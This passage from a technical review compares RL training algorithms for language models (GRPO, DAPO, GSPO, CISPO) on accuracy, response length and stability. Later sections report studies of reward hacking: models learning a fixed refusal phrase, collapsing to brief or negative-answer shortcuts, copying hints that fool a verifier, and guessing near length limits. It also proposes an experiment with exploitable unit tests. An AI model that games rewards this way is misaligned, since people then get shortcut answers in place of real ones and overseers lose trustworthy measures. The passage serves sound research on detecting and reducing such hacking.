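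Zhou also made only two updates per batch, and clipping can affect only the second. CISPO's treatment of rare tokens therefore had less opportunity to make a difference than it would in a run with sixteen updates per batch.

The gaps between the algorithms are small compared with the gains from training. GRPO and DAPO are 2.15 points apart, while every algorithm gained at least 7.68 points over the starting model. DAPO scored lowest of the four on the 2024 AIME and highest on the 2025 AIME. Zhou sampled 32 responses to each AIME question, which reduces noise in the test, but trained each model only once and gives no error bars. Zhou notes that the results may not hold for larger models or longer training.

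Zhou's 2-point gap could easily be luck, judging by repeated runs in another study. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with the same algorithm, changing only the random seed. The two models scored 16.45% and 12.43% on a test of school mathematics, a difference of 4 points. This is only a rough guide, because the algorithm was DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and because its scores varied much less at 1.5 billion parameters.

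### Performance ceilings in longer runs

A short run can favour the wrong algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* addresses this by fitting a curve to each run and estimating where performance would level off. If $C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ the share of correct answers at the start and $R_C$ the share after training, the curve is

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1+(C_\text{mid}/C)^B}.$$

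Here $A$ is the ceiling, $C_\text{mid}$ is the computation needed for half of the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply performance rises. Suppose two algorithms start at 30% and both have $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and needs 3,000. The first scores higher after 1,000 GPU-hours (40% versus 37.5%), but the second scores higher after 10,000 (about 53% versus 48%).

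The Meta team compared DAPO's loss with those of GSPO and CISPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 steps, they measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics questions, with sixteen responses to each, which is much less noisy than testing on the thirty questions of one AIME. GSPO and CISPO both had a substantially higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. The team did not include GRPO with its original clipping in this comparison, because their starting recipe already used DAPO's clipping limits.

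CISPO therefore did better than DAPO in both large experiments and in Zhou's small one, although the gap in Zhou's averages was under a point. GSPO came close to the top in the Meta team's experiment but did badly in the 104-billion-parameter run. One likely reason is that the Meta team fine-tuned its model before reinforcement learning, so the model didn't have to discover long reasoning. The team also controlled length directly. When a response had used up its reasoning budget, the software inserted a phrase that ended the reasoning and made the model answer. An algorithm that does little to lengthen responses is at less of a disadvantage under these conditions.

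Some other choices mattered as much as the loss, while others hardly mattered. Computing the model's output layer at higher precision, a fix MiniMax had used for M1, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. It made little difference whether advantages were divided by the spread within a group, divided by the spread across the whole batch, or left undivided. Averaging the loss worked best when every question had equal weight, regardless of the total length of its responses.

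The Meta team also plotted complete recipes labeled DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, and its own recipe had the highest ceiling. The recipes differ in many settings, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### Model size

Li's study is the only one here that trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its main result is that the ranking of algorithms reverses as models grow. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO, came last among the main methods for learning from fixed data, with 38.67% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At 7 billion it came first with 85.82%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions fell from first to last. This result is easy to misread because none of these methods is GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or CISPO.

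Li tested versions of GRPO, GSPO and CISPO only on the two smallest models, because each run needed twice as many GPUs. DAPO was not included. The GSM8K scores were:

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO version with a token-level loss | GSPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.56 | 32.45 | 19.86 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.16 | 58.00 | 39.58 | 5.23 |

The GRPO score at 1.5 billion parameters is an average of three runs, which scored between 57.47% and 58.61%, so GRPO's lead is far larger than the variation between runs. But the GSPO score comes from a checkpoint saved after the first of three passes through the data, and GSPO might have improved with the other two.

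The CISPO scores are below those of the untrained model, which suggests a fault in the setup. Between 73% and 85% of tokens were outside the clipping limits, and the software could not compute a valid KL value. Li's version also differs from MiniMax's. Li limited the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, but MiniMax set no lower limit. Li also describes CISPO as working on whole sentences, but MiniMax's version works on tokens. The results therefore reflect Li's implementation more than the algorithm MiniMax published.

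In Li's other tests, the gap in accuracy between algorithms depended heavily on the benchmark. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods, including GRPO, spanned 19.33 points on GSM8K, the source of their training questions, but 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set. Some of the differences in accuracy also come from the format of the answers. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.69% when the checker required an exact format and 62.9% when it accepted other forms. An algorithm can therefore appear to improve a model's mathematics when it has only trained the model to write its answer in the expected place.

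### Which parts of DAPO help

DAPO combines several changes to GRPO, and their value depends on the starting model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such changes one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each size, they used both the pretrained base model and the version Qwen had already trained to follow instructions and reason.

The token-level loss worked well on the base models but added little to the already trained ones. Raising the upper clipping limit encouraged useful exploration in the trained models, and the smaller model's performance tended to improve as the limit rose. Leaving overlong responses out of the loss helped with short and medium-length reasoning but did little for long reasoning.

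The researchers then combined a token-level loss with a different normalisation, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread across the whole batch. With PPO's ordinary clipping and no value model, this simple combination scored higher on average than GRPO or DAPO on six mathematics tests. In the baseline experiments, models that Qwen had already trained improved by only about 2 points, which leaves little room for one algorithm to beat another.

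Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian then tested the models on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
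| BBH (varied reasoning) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

In Lian's comparison, DAPO matched or beat GRPO on all four tests, but in Zhou's it came last. Lian gives a single score for each model and test, and most of the gaps are small. Lian also switched off dynamic sampling for these scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Dynamic sampling produced the largest single gain in the DAPO team's own tests, but Lian found that it didn't improve accuracy and added more than 25% to the time per step. Accuracy peaked around step 75, then improved less with dynamic sampling than without it. Lian suggests that the method can remove all the correct responses to a question, so that training reinforces the best of the bad ones. DAPO's published rule doesn't do this, because it keeps every response in a group that contains both correct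 and incorrect ones. Either Lian's version followed a different rule or something else caused the result.

Results for the KL penalty are just as uneven. The penalty made almost no difference to Zhou's GRPO, which averaged 48.22 without it and 47.83 with it. In Lian's experiments, coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 worked best, and the 0.04 that DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath* made the model considerably worse. Removing the penalty led to collapse in the first stage of training the 104-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their trillion-parameter model on its own best responses, then trained it further without the penalty, and training remained stable. A KL penalty thus seems most useful in long runs that start from a base model, where the policy has to change the most.

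### Loss averaging and response length

How an algorithm averages its loss had the clearest effect on response length. In a separate experiment on the 104-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues changed only this setting. Responses grew considerably longer with a token-level loss and stayed about the same with a response-level loss.

Lian also reports longer responses under DAPO's token-level loss than under GRPO's response-level loss. GRPO had a KL penalty, which DAPO lacks, but the penalty is unlikely to explain the difference, because weakening it made GRPO's responses shorter rather than longer. The longer responses weren't necessarily more accurate.

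Both results conflict with a simple reading of the Dr. GRPO argument, but the formulas allow either outcome, depending on whether the long responses in a group tend to be right or wrong. Neither study reports lengths separately for right and wrong answers or for easy and hard questions, so it is still unknown whether this explains the difference.

A response-level loss doesn't always keep length flat either. Responses grew longer under GRPO while the reward was rising in the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, and R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its training. The safer conclusion is that responses in these two experiments were longer with a token-level loss than with a response-level one.

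Tang and colleagues used this difference to train their trillion-parameter model. They began with a token-level loss to encourage long reasoning. They then had the model answer each question several times, kept the shortest correct answer, and had the model remove redundant passages from it. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened answers and continued reinforcement learning with a response-level loss. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning. Since accuracy rose after they shortened the reasoning, much of its original length was probably unnecessary.

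### Growth without better answers

Two further experiments on length support this. Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model with maximum response lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, responses were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only slightly higher. They also tracked easy questions that the model got right on its first attempt, and its responses to those questions kept getting longer.

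However, the researchers chose a new set of easy questions from each training batch, so harder questions entering the set could account for some of the growth.

Their explanation is that a token-level loss gives more credit to long responses, so the model learns that length is a safe way to earn reward. This is incomplete, because a long wrong answer also receives a larger total penalty. Responses will grow only if the push towards long right answers is stronger than the push away from long wrong ones. A question that the model answers correctly in all sixteen attempts can't change the policy, so longer answers to such questions must be a habit carried over from training on harder ones.

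This makes length exploitation a plausible description, but Tang and colleagues report the easy-question curve only for training that began with a token-level loss. To confirm that the objective was the cause, they would have to track the same easy questions under both kinds of loss.

The reward can also cause runaway length by omitting a requirement. In one run, the format rule required only that the reasoning appear between opening and closing tags. Response length shot up while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule stopped this by giving no credit unless the answer was also in tags and the response ended properly right after them.

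The extra text didn't raise the reward, so it wasn't reward hacking by the usual definition, although Tang and colleagues say the model exploited the loose rule. A better explanation may be that all tokens in a response share one advantage. When nonsense follows a correct answer, training reinforces both, and the loose rule didn't penalize the nonsense. GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all assign advantages this way, so they should all be vulnerable to the same mistake.

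Lian describes the opposite failure as reward hacking. With a weak KL penalty, GRPO produced very short answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. If those answers were correct, the reward measured what it was meant to, and they would count as hacking only if the trainer also wanted to see the reasoning. Lian found that giving more weight to the format reward made the answers more complete.

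In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues showed how far length can vary within a single model. They gave questions of low, medium and high difficulty different system prompts and different length limits. The finished model then had three modes:

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
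| High | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

The high mode uses more than twice as many tokens as the medium mode and scores 0.6 points higher on the AIME and 4.3 points higher on the HMMT, a harder competition for school students. All three modes use the same weights and training algorithm, so a user can change the length of this model's responses almost ninefold by changing the prompt and token limit.

### Reasoning style and model size

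Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model divided its reasoning into numbered steps with headings, although the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. It also checked its own results. In one example, it calculated the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylinder, compared the result with a known formula, and rechecked the integration. In other responses, it tried a second method before settling on an answer.

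The researchers had to add a specially designed reward to get structured formatting and self-checking from the 104-billion-parameter model. If that is right, model size and the reward both affect reasoning style, even when the training method stays the same. But the claim rests on one sentence, with no description of the added reward and no data on how often either model checked its work. The trillion-parameter model also had some guidance on format. Its reward included a point for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, though this didn't require headings or checks.

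One habit clearly comes from the reward. Near what seemed to be its length limit, the model sometimes abandoned its reasoning and guessed, which Tang and colleagues call "context anxiety". In a problem about counting triangles in a grid, it mentioned the time it had spent and settled on 20. A response that runs out of tokens before its closing tags earns nothing, while a guess in the correct format earns the format point and may also earn the correctness point. Such a guess therefore has a positive advantage under any of the four algorithms when most responses in its group run out of tokens.

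The researchers also measured how often the trillion-parameter model solved a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They conclude that training first uncovers new ways of reasoning and later makes the successful ones more common. The algorithm might affect style in either phase, early on by changing which rare patterns appear, or later by changing how strongly training concentrates on a few of them.

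None of these experiments tested that possibility. Tang and colleagues illustrated the style of their finished model but didn't compare self-checking, backtracking or headings across their GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO runs. Zhou reported only accuracy. Li measured whether answers followed the required format, and Lian observed that some GRPO answers lacked reasoning, but neither counted features of the reasoning text. Responses grow faster under CISPO and may well contain more self-checks just because they are longer, so a useful comparison would have to count checks per thousand tokens as well as per response.

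### Results by outcome

| Outcome | Result | Agreement between studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | CISPO and GSPO had a higher ceiling than DAPO in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. GRPO was first and DAPO last in Zhou's comparison, but DAPO without dynamic sampling was ahead of GRPO in Lian's. | No consistent ranking of all four. CISPO was ahead of DAPO in both studies that compared their accuracy, by a small margin in Zhou's. |
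| Speed of learning | CISPO was fastest, followed by DAPO and GRPO. | One study of all three, by Tang and colleagues. MiniMax also found CISPO faster than DAPO. |
| Stability | CISPO was least stable, followed by DAPO and GRPO. GSPO kept entropy high. | One study of all four, with no reported repeats. Karaman and colleagues also saw entropy fall under CISPO, but it rose under DAPO. |
| Length and loss averaging | Responses were longer with a token-level loss than with a response-level loss. | Tang and colleagues and Lian agree. |
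| Length under GSPO | Responses grew little or became shorter. | Tang and colleagues agree with Meituan's first experiment, but adding harder questions reversed Meituan's result. |
| Length on easy questions | Responses kept growing on questions the model already solved. | One study, by Tang and colleagues, of a single training method. |
| Style | Step headings and self-checking appeared unaided at a trillion parameters but needed an added reward at 104 billion. | One study, by Tang and colleagues, without counts and without a comparison of the four algorithms. |

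## Controlled comparisons where the reward can be exploited

A comparison can test for reward hacking directly if the researchers know the flaw in the reward and measure the true quality of the responses separately. Three papers from 2026 do this. Only one compares GRPO with DAPO, and none tests GSPO or CISPO.

### GRPO and DAPO under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images, then rewarded them for refusing. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward and doesn't divide by the spread. Only the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned the top reward of +5. Some questions were harmless and others risky, but this didn't affect the reward.

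The paper's main text says every other response scored −1, but its appendix gives a more complicated rule. A response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored +1 even without the exact phrase, and any response over 15 words lost 0.5 for every 5 extra words. An ordinary 65-word answer therefore scored −6. A model could raise its reward a lot just by writing shorter responses, before it found the phrase.

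After training, the researchers used an independent judge model to decide which responses were hacks. Across the three sizes, the hacking rate was 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion, so it went from about as vulnerable as RLOO to the least vulnerable of the three. All three algorithms damaged the models a lot. Even at 8 billion parameters, the judge rated DAPO's responses worse than the starting model's on 73.9% of the harmless questions.

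Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, but their evidence is limited. The test had 500 questions, so each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The gap of 14 to 19 points between GRPO and DAPO at 2 billion parameters is much larger than that, but DAPO's lead at 8 billion may be noise. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the rates would change with a different random seed. The algorithms also shared a learning rate and most other settings, and the paper doesn't report tuning them individually.

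The judge came from the same model family as the models it judged. Its instructions listed short template refusals as a sign of hacking but told it not to count correct refusals of risky requests. A model that refused everything would therefore have a hacking rate roughly equal to the share of harmless questions, and RLOO's nearly constant 67–68% may be that maximum. With this reward, a program that counted the exact phrase could have measured the hack more reliably.

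A larger problem is that GRPO also gained reward most slowly, at least at 2 billion parameters. The reward gave low scores to useful answers to harmless questions, so an algorithm that optimised it well had to produce more hacks. GRPO's apparent resistance to hacking could just be slow learning. Ruling this out would have required comparing models that had gained the same reward.

### Explanations for the gap

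Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the spread of the rewards, which they say dilutes extreme values. If one of eight responses gets a reward of +5 and the others get −1, the successful response has an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO's value would be the same if the phrase were rewarded with +500. This could explain why RLOO learned the hack faster than GRPO, but not the gap between GRPO and DAPO, because DAPO also divides by the spread, as do GSPO and CISPO.

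RLOO also differed from GRPO in its KL penalty, which the researchers subtracted from the reward. With rewards this large, the penalty would have had little influence. They could have separated the two explanations by running GRPO without the division, but they report no such test.

They credit DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they say help larger models keep their responses varied. But they list only one clipping value for DAPO, 0.2. They don't mention dynamic sampling, and they used the same KL coefficient for DAPO as for GRPO, 0.04. The run labelled DAPO may therefore have differed from GRPO mainly in its token-level loss.

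If so, the result at 2 billion parameters is surprising. GRPO's response-level loss favours short exploits, so the model trained with GRPO should have learned an eight-word refusal sooner. The length penalty may have had the opposite effect, since a token-level loss penalises long responses with very low rewards more heavily. This explanation is also untested, and it doesn't account for why the gap disappeared in larger models.

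### Changing the algorithm or the reward

In their other experiments, Yao and colleagues kept GRPO and changed the reward. Their *outcome-only* reward gave higher scores for refusing risky questions and answering harmless ones. For ambiguous questions, it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, whatever the image showed. The *answer-aware* reward lowered the score for refusing an ambiguous question to −0.2 and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.

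The table shows the change in hacking rate, in percentage points. The ranges reflect GRPO's reported range of 48–53%.

| Change | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO to DAPO, extreme reward | +14 to +19 | −4.5 to +0.5 | −7.5 to −2.5 |
| Outcome-only to answer-aware reward, GRPO | −17.1 (42.6% to 25.5%) | −16.6 (33.2% to 16.6%) | −4.6 (19.1% to 14.5%) |

At 2 billion parameters, the algorithm and the reward affected hacking by similar amounts, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different rewards, questions and starting models. The better reward reduced hacking at every size, including 32 billion parameters, where the rate fell from 18.3% to 11.9%. But switching from GRPO to DAPO increased hacking in the smallest model and may have reduced it in the largest one tested.

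More detailed rewards don't always reduce hacking. When the researchers added a reward for mentioning objects in the image, hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes. The scoring program only looked for keywords, so a model could earn the reward by naming objects without using them in its answer. On questions about charts, a judge model checked the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

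*Multi-Reward Hacking* makes a fairer comparison by changing only the algorithm or only the reward between runs. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and programming, rewarding correctness and giving an equal bonus for something easier. In mathematics, the bonus was for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative answer, which was correct for only about 5% of the problems. In programming, it was for a program that finished within 60 milliseconds or within 3 milliseconds, which was too fast for any correct solution.

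When the two rewards were added together, the models largely stopped trying to solve the problems. One problem was to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The correct answer is 4, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the brevity bonus wrote only "1" in an answer template, using eight tokens.

The next table gives the percentage of problems where at least one of four attempts was correct. In the last column, the bonus counted only if the answer was also correct.

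| Bonus and model size | GRPO, no bonus | GRPO, added bonus | Dr. GRPO, added bonus | GRPO, bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short response, 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 45.3 |
| Short response, 4 billion | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 58.1 |
| Negative answer, 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 49.4 |
| Negative answer, 4 billion | 63.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 63.2 |
| Program under 60 ms, 1.7 billion | 32.5 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 35.5 |
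| Program under 60 ms, 4 billion | 59.3 | 35.0 | 39.1 | 59.5 |
| Program under 3 ms, 1.7 billion | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 33.5 |
| Program under 3 ms, 4 billion | 59.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.5 |

Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO changed accuracy by at most 4.1 points and did not always improve it. Changing the reward raised accuracy by 24.5 to 59.1 points. Dr. GRPO weights the tokens in a group the same way DAPO does, and the GRPO runs already used DAPO's clipping limits, so the experiment is a fairly good guide to DAPO's core formula, although DAPO, unlike Dr. GRPO, divides by the spread. The experiment did not test GSPO's whole-response ratio or CISPO's treatment of clipped tokens.

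A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in mathematics either. The models still collapsed into the rewarded shortcut with a coefficient of 0.01, and although they avoided it with a coefficient of 1, they learned almost nothing.

### Differences due to chance

The same paper also trained Llama models with a bonus for responses under 128 tokens. At 3 billion parameters, the GRPO model guessed answers without reasoning, while the Dr. GRPO model fitted some reasoning into the limit and was much more accurate. At 8 billion parameters, the result was the other way round. The ranking seems to reverse with model size, as Yao and colleagues reported for DAPO.

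However, *Multi-Reward Hacking* contains an accidental repeat of the GRPO run. After GRPO's normalisation, another of the paper's reward formulas gives exactly the same advantages as the added bonus, so the two runs differ only by chance. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one run kept reasoning and got 55–62% of answers right, while the other collapsed to guesses of 6 to 8 tokens and got 26–29% right.

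Chance can therefore make as much difference as the algorithm appears to. Yao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so their rankings may be equally fragile.

### When dividing by the spread favours a shortcut

*Multi-Reward Hacking* also analyses a simplified policy that can make an honest attempt, take a shortcut or do neither. When correctness and the bonus are rewarded equally, the policy ends up taking the shortcut almost every time under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but at different speeds. In one calculation, the shortcut reached 99% of responses after 10,235 steps under GRPO and 22,445 under Dr. GRPO.

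If the bonus is smaller than the main reward, the two algorithms can settle on different behaviours. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 when it does, while the shortcut always earns 0.1. Honest attempts earn three times as much on average, and Dr. GRPO learns to make them.

GRPO may learn the shortcut instead. In a group of eight, one response might take the shortcut and earn 0.1 while the seven honest attempts fail and earn zero. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives the shortcut an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. Dr. GRPO skips this division and gives it an advantage of 0.0875. In the simplified model, GRPO learned the shortcut when 60% of the starting responses took it, and learned to make honest attempts when 85% of the starting responses were honest.

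GRPO did better than Dr. GRPO on easier tasks. When honest attempts succeeded 70% of the time, GRPO learned to make them as long as the bonus was below 0.88, while Dr. GRPO needed a bonus below 0.7.

The division that Yao and colleagues credit with diluting large rewards can thus also amplify small ones. When rewards are only 0 or 1, it changes only how fast the model learns, but when a bonus is added, it can change which behaviour the model learns. All four algorithms divide this way, so none has an obvious advantage over the others.

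The researchers also tested GRPO with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed, scoring 4.0%, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%. This fits the analysis, since the smaller model would more often have failed every honest attempt in a group. The researchers did not test Dr. GRPO with a smaller bonus in a language model.

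### Equal rewards for correct answers and hacks

Hacks can also replace correct answers when both earn the same reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying it earned full reward for a wrong answer.

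The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, so hacking was common before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with GRPO on only 320 responses. The share of responses that the program accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same for all five random seeds and for a second mixture of fine-tuning examples.

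To explain this, Moya and colleagues derive when hacks become a larger share of accepted responses under plain gradient ascent. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. This share grows when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2>0.$$

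The first term is positive if moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself even though hacks and correct answers receive the same reward.

The starting share of hacks among accepted responses also matters. In a small simulation, correctness kept rising when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

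GRPO was the only standard algorithm in the language-model experiment, so the result can't be used to rank the four. The researchers made at most one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and they divided the loss by a constant instead of each response's length. Under these settings, the core formulas of DAPO and CISPO would have given nearly the same updates. The experiment shows that GRPO can learn a reward hack quickly and almost completely, which is a reason to be cautious about advice to treat it as the safe choice.

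To remedy this, Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses, checking each answer in full, and used the results to push the model away from hacks. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, or about 72 per run.

They also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers. The record contains the checker's scores and the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show which accepted answers are correct. Swapping the correct answers with the hacks would leave the record unchanged, so an update that removed hacks before the swap would remove correct answers after it.

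Choosing between GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO has the same limit, because none of them adds information about correctness. One of them could still reduce hacking on a particular task, for example if its loss favours short responses and the solutions that don't exploit the reward are shorter.

### An experiment with all four algorithms

Programming would be a good setting for a direct test. The reward would come from tests that the model can see and pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. Hidden tests would check whether the program works. The problems should be solvable, so that the model can either solve them honestly or exploit the visible tests. A loose format rule like the one in Tang and colleagues' experiment wouldn't be enough, because the text it allowed earned no extra reward.

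All runs would use the same questions, KL penalty, question selection and length penalty, and would start from the same model, which would already use the exploit at a known low rate, such as 1%. Each algorithm would need about 16 updates per batch for clipping to matter. The researchers should tune each algorithm with the same amount of computing on a version of the task without the loophole, so that an algorithm doesn't look resistant to hacking because of a poor learning rate.

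Some runs should change only the loss averaging and others only the ratio and clipping rule, because comparing complete recipes would show which one leads to the least reward hacking but not why. The experiment should include one exploit that is shorter than an honest solution and one that is longer, to test the prediction that a response-level loss favours short exploits.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between seeds. If hacking rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 15-point difference between two algorithms takes about eight runs of each (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). It could take many more if some runs collapse completely and others don't, as happened with the Llama models.

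The researchers should save each model often during training and compare hacking at the same level of training reward as well as after the same number of steps. At a reward of 80%, for example, one model might solve 70% of the problems and exploit the tests on another 10%, while a second model might solve 40% and exploit the tests on 40%. Hidden tests would identify most of these hacks, and human reviewers who don't know which algorithm produced each program could check a sample. Further runs that include the hidden tests in the reward would show the effect of a better reward under the same conditions.

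If all four algorithms have the same hacking rate at the same reward, any differences in hacking after a fixed number of steps come from learning speed. If one algorithm has a consistently higher rate at the same reward, it favours the exploit over honest solutions.

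## Which algorithms the labs use in 2026

DeepSeek still trains with GRPO and MiniMax with CISPO, but both labs have changed their formulas, and Qwen has published a successor to GSPO. Most of the controlled comparisons therefore tested older versions of the algorithms than those used to train the labs' newer models.

### DeepSeek: a revised GRPO

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a single reinforcement-learning stage that covered reasoning, agent tasks (in which the model uses tools over many steps) and human preferences. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls the algorithm GRPO and keeps its token ratios, clipping and response-level loss. The advantage is different:

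$$\hat A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

In V3.2, DeepSeek no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This is one of the two changes in Dr. GRPO; DeepSeek did not adopt the other, which removes the division by response length. Dropping the standard deviation matters because V3.2's reward for reasoning combined correctness with a length penalty and a language-consistency term. Under the old formula, even a small bonus could produce a large advantage when few responses in the group earned it.

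DeepSeek also drops some wrong answers from the update. It multiplies each response's clipped term by a mask:

$$M_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_i<0 \text{ and } \dfrac{1}{|o_i|}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log\frac{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}>\delta,\\[6pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average in this condition is the negative logarithm of GSPO's ratio $s_i$. DeepSeek therefore discards a wrong answer when $s_i$ falls below $e^{-\delta}$, as GSPO's lower clipping limit does. DeepSeek sets no such limit for right answers, and it still uses token ratios for the responses it keeps. It reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes the model has become unlikely to make can mislead it. The mask made some otherwise unstable runs more stable.

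In the last change to the formula, DeepSeek corrects the KL penalty by multiplying it by the importance ratio. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the original penalty pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99, before multiplying by the coefficient $\beta$. The corrected penalty uses a weight of 4.6 if the policy hasn't changed since sampling. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

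### DeepSeek-V4 and on-policy distillation

DeepSeek kept GRPO for V4 but moved it to an earlier stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and then GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model through *on-policy distillation*, which entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage.

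In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model calculates the probabilities it would have given each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets guidance at every token instead of one score for the whole response.

With $N$ teachers $\pi_{E_i}$ and a weight $w_i$ for each, DeepSeek minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big).$$

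A version that needs less compute reuses reinforcement-learning software and scores only the token the student wrote. The token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the advantage is −0.69. DeepSeek found these estimates too noisy, so V4's training compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, at every position.

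This stage has no group of scored responses, so GRPO can influence the final V4 model only through the specialists. Anything a specialist learned from a flawed reward can pass to the student, because the loss measures only how closely the student matches its teachers.

DeepSeek also trained different specialists for each of V4's three levels of reasoning effort. It used the same algorithm for all of them but varied the length penalties and context windows, which made some specialists reason for longer than others.

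### Qwen: from GSPO to SAPO

The Qwen team introduced GSPO because it considered token ratios a mistake. Its successor, SAPO, uses token ratios again. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the clipping limits with a smooth curve, so a token loses influence gradually as its ratio moves away from 1. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on this work, gives SAPO's objective as

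$$\mathcal J_{\text{SAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho_{i,t}-1)\big)\,\hat A_i\right].$$

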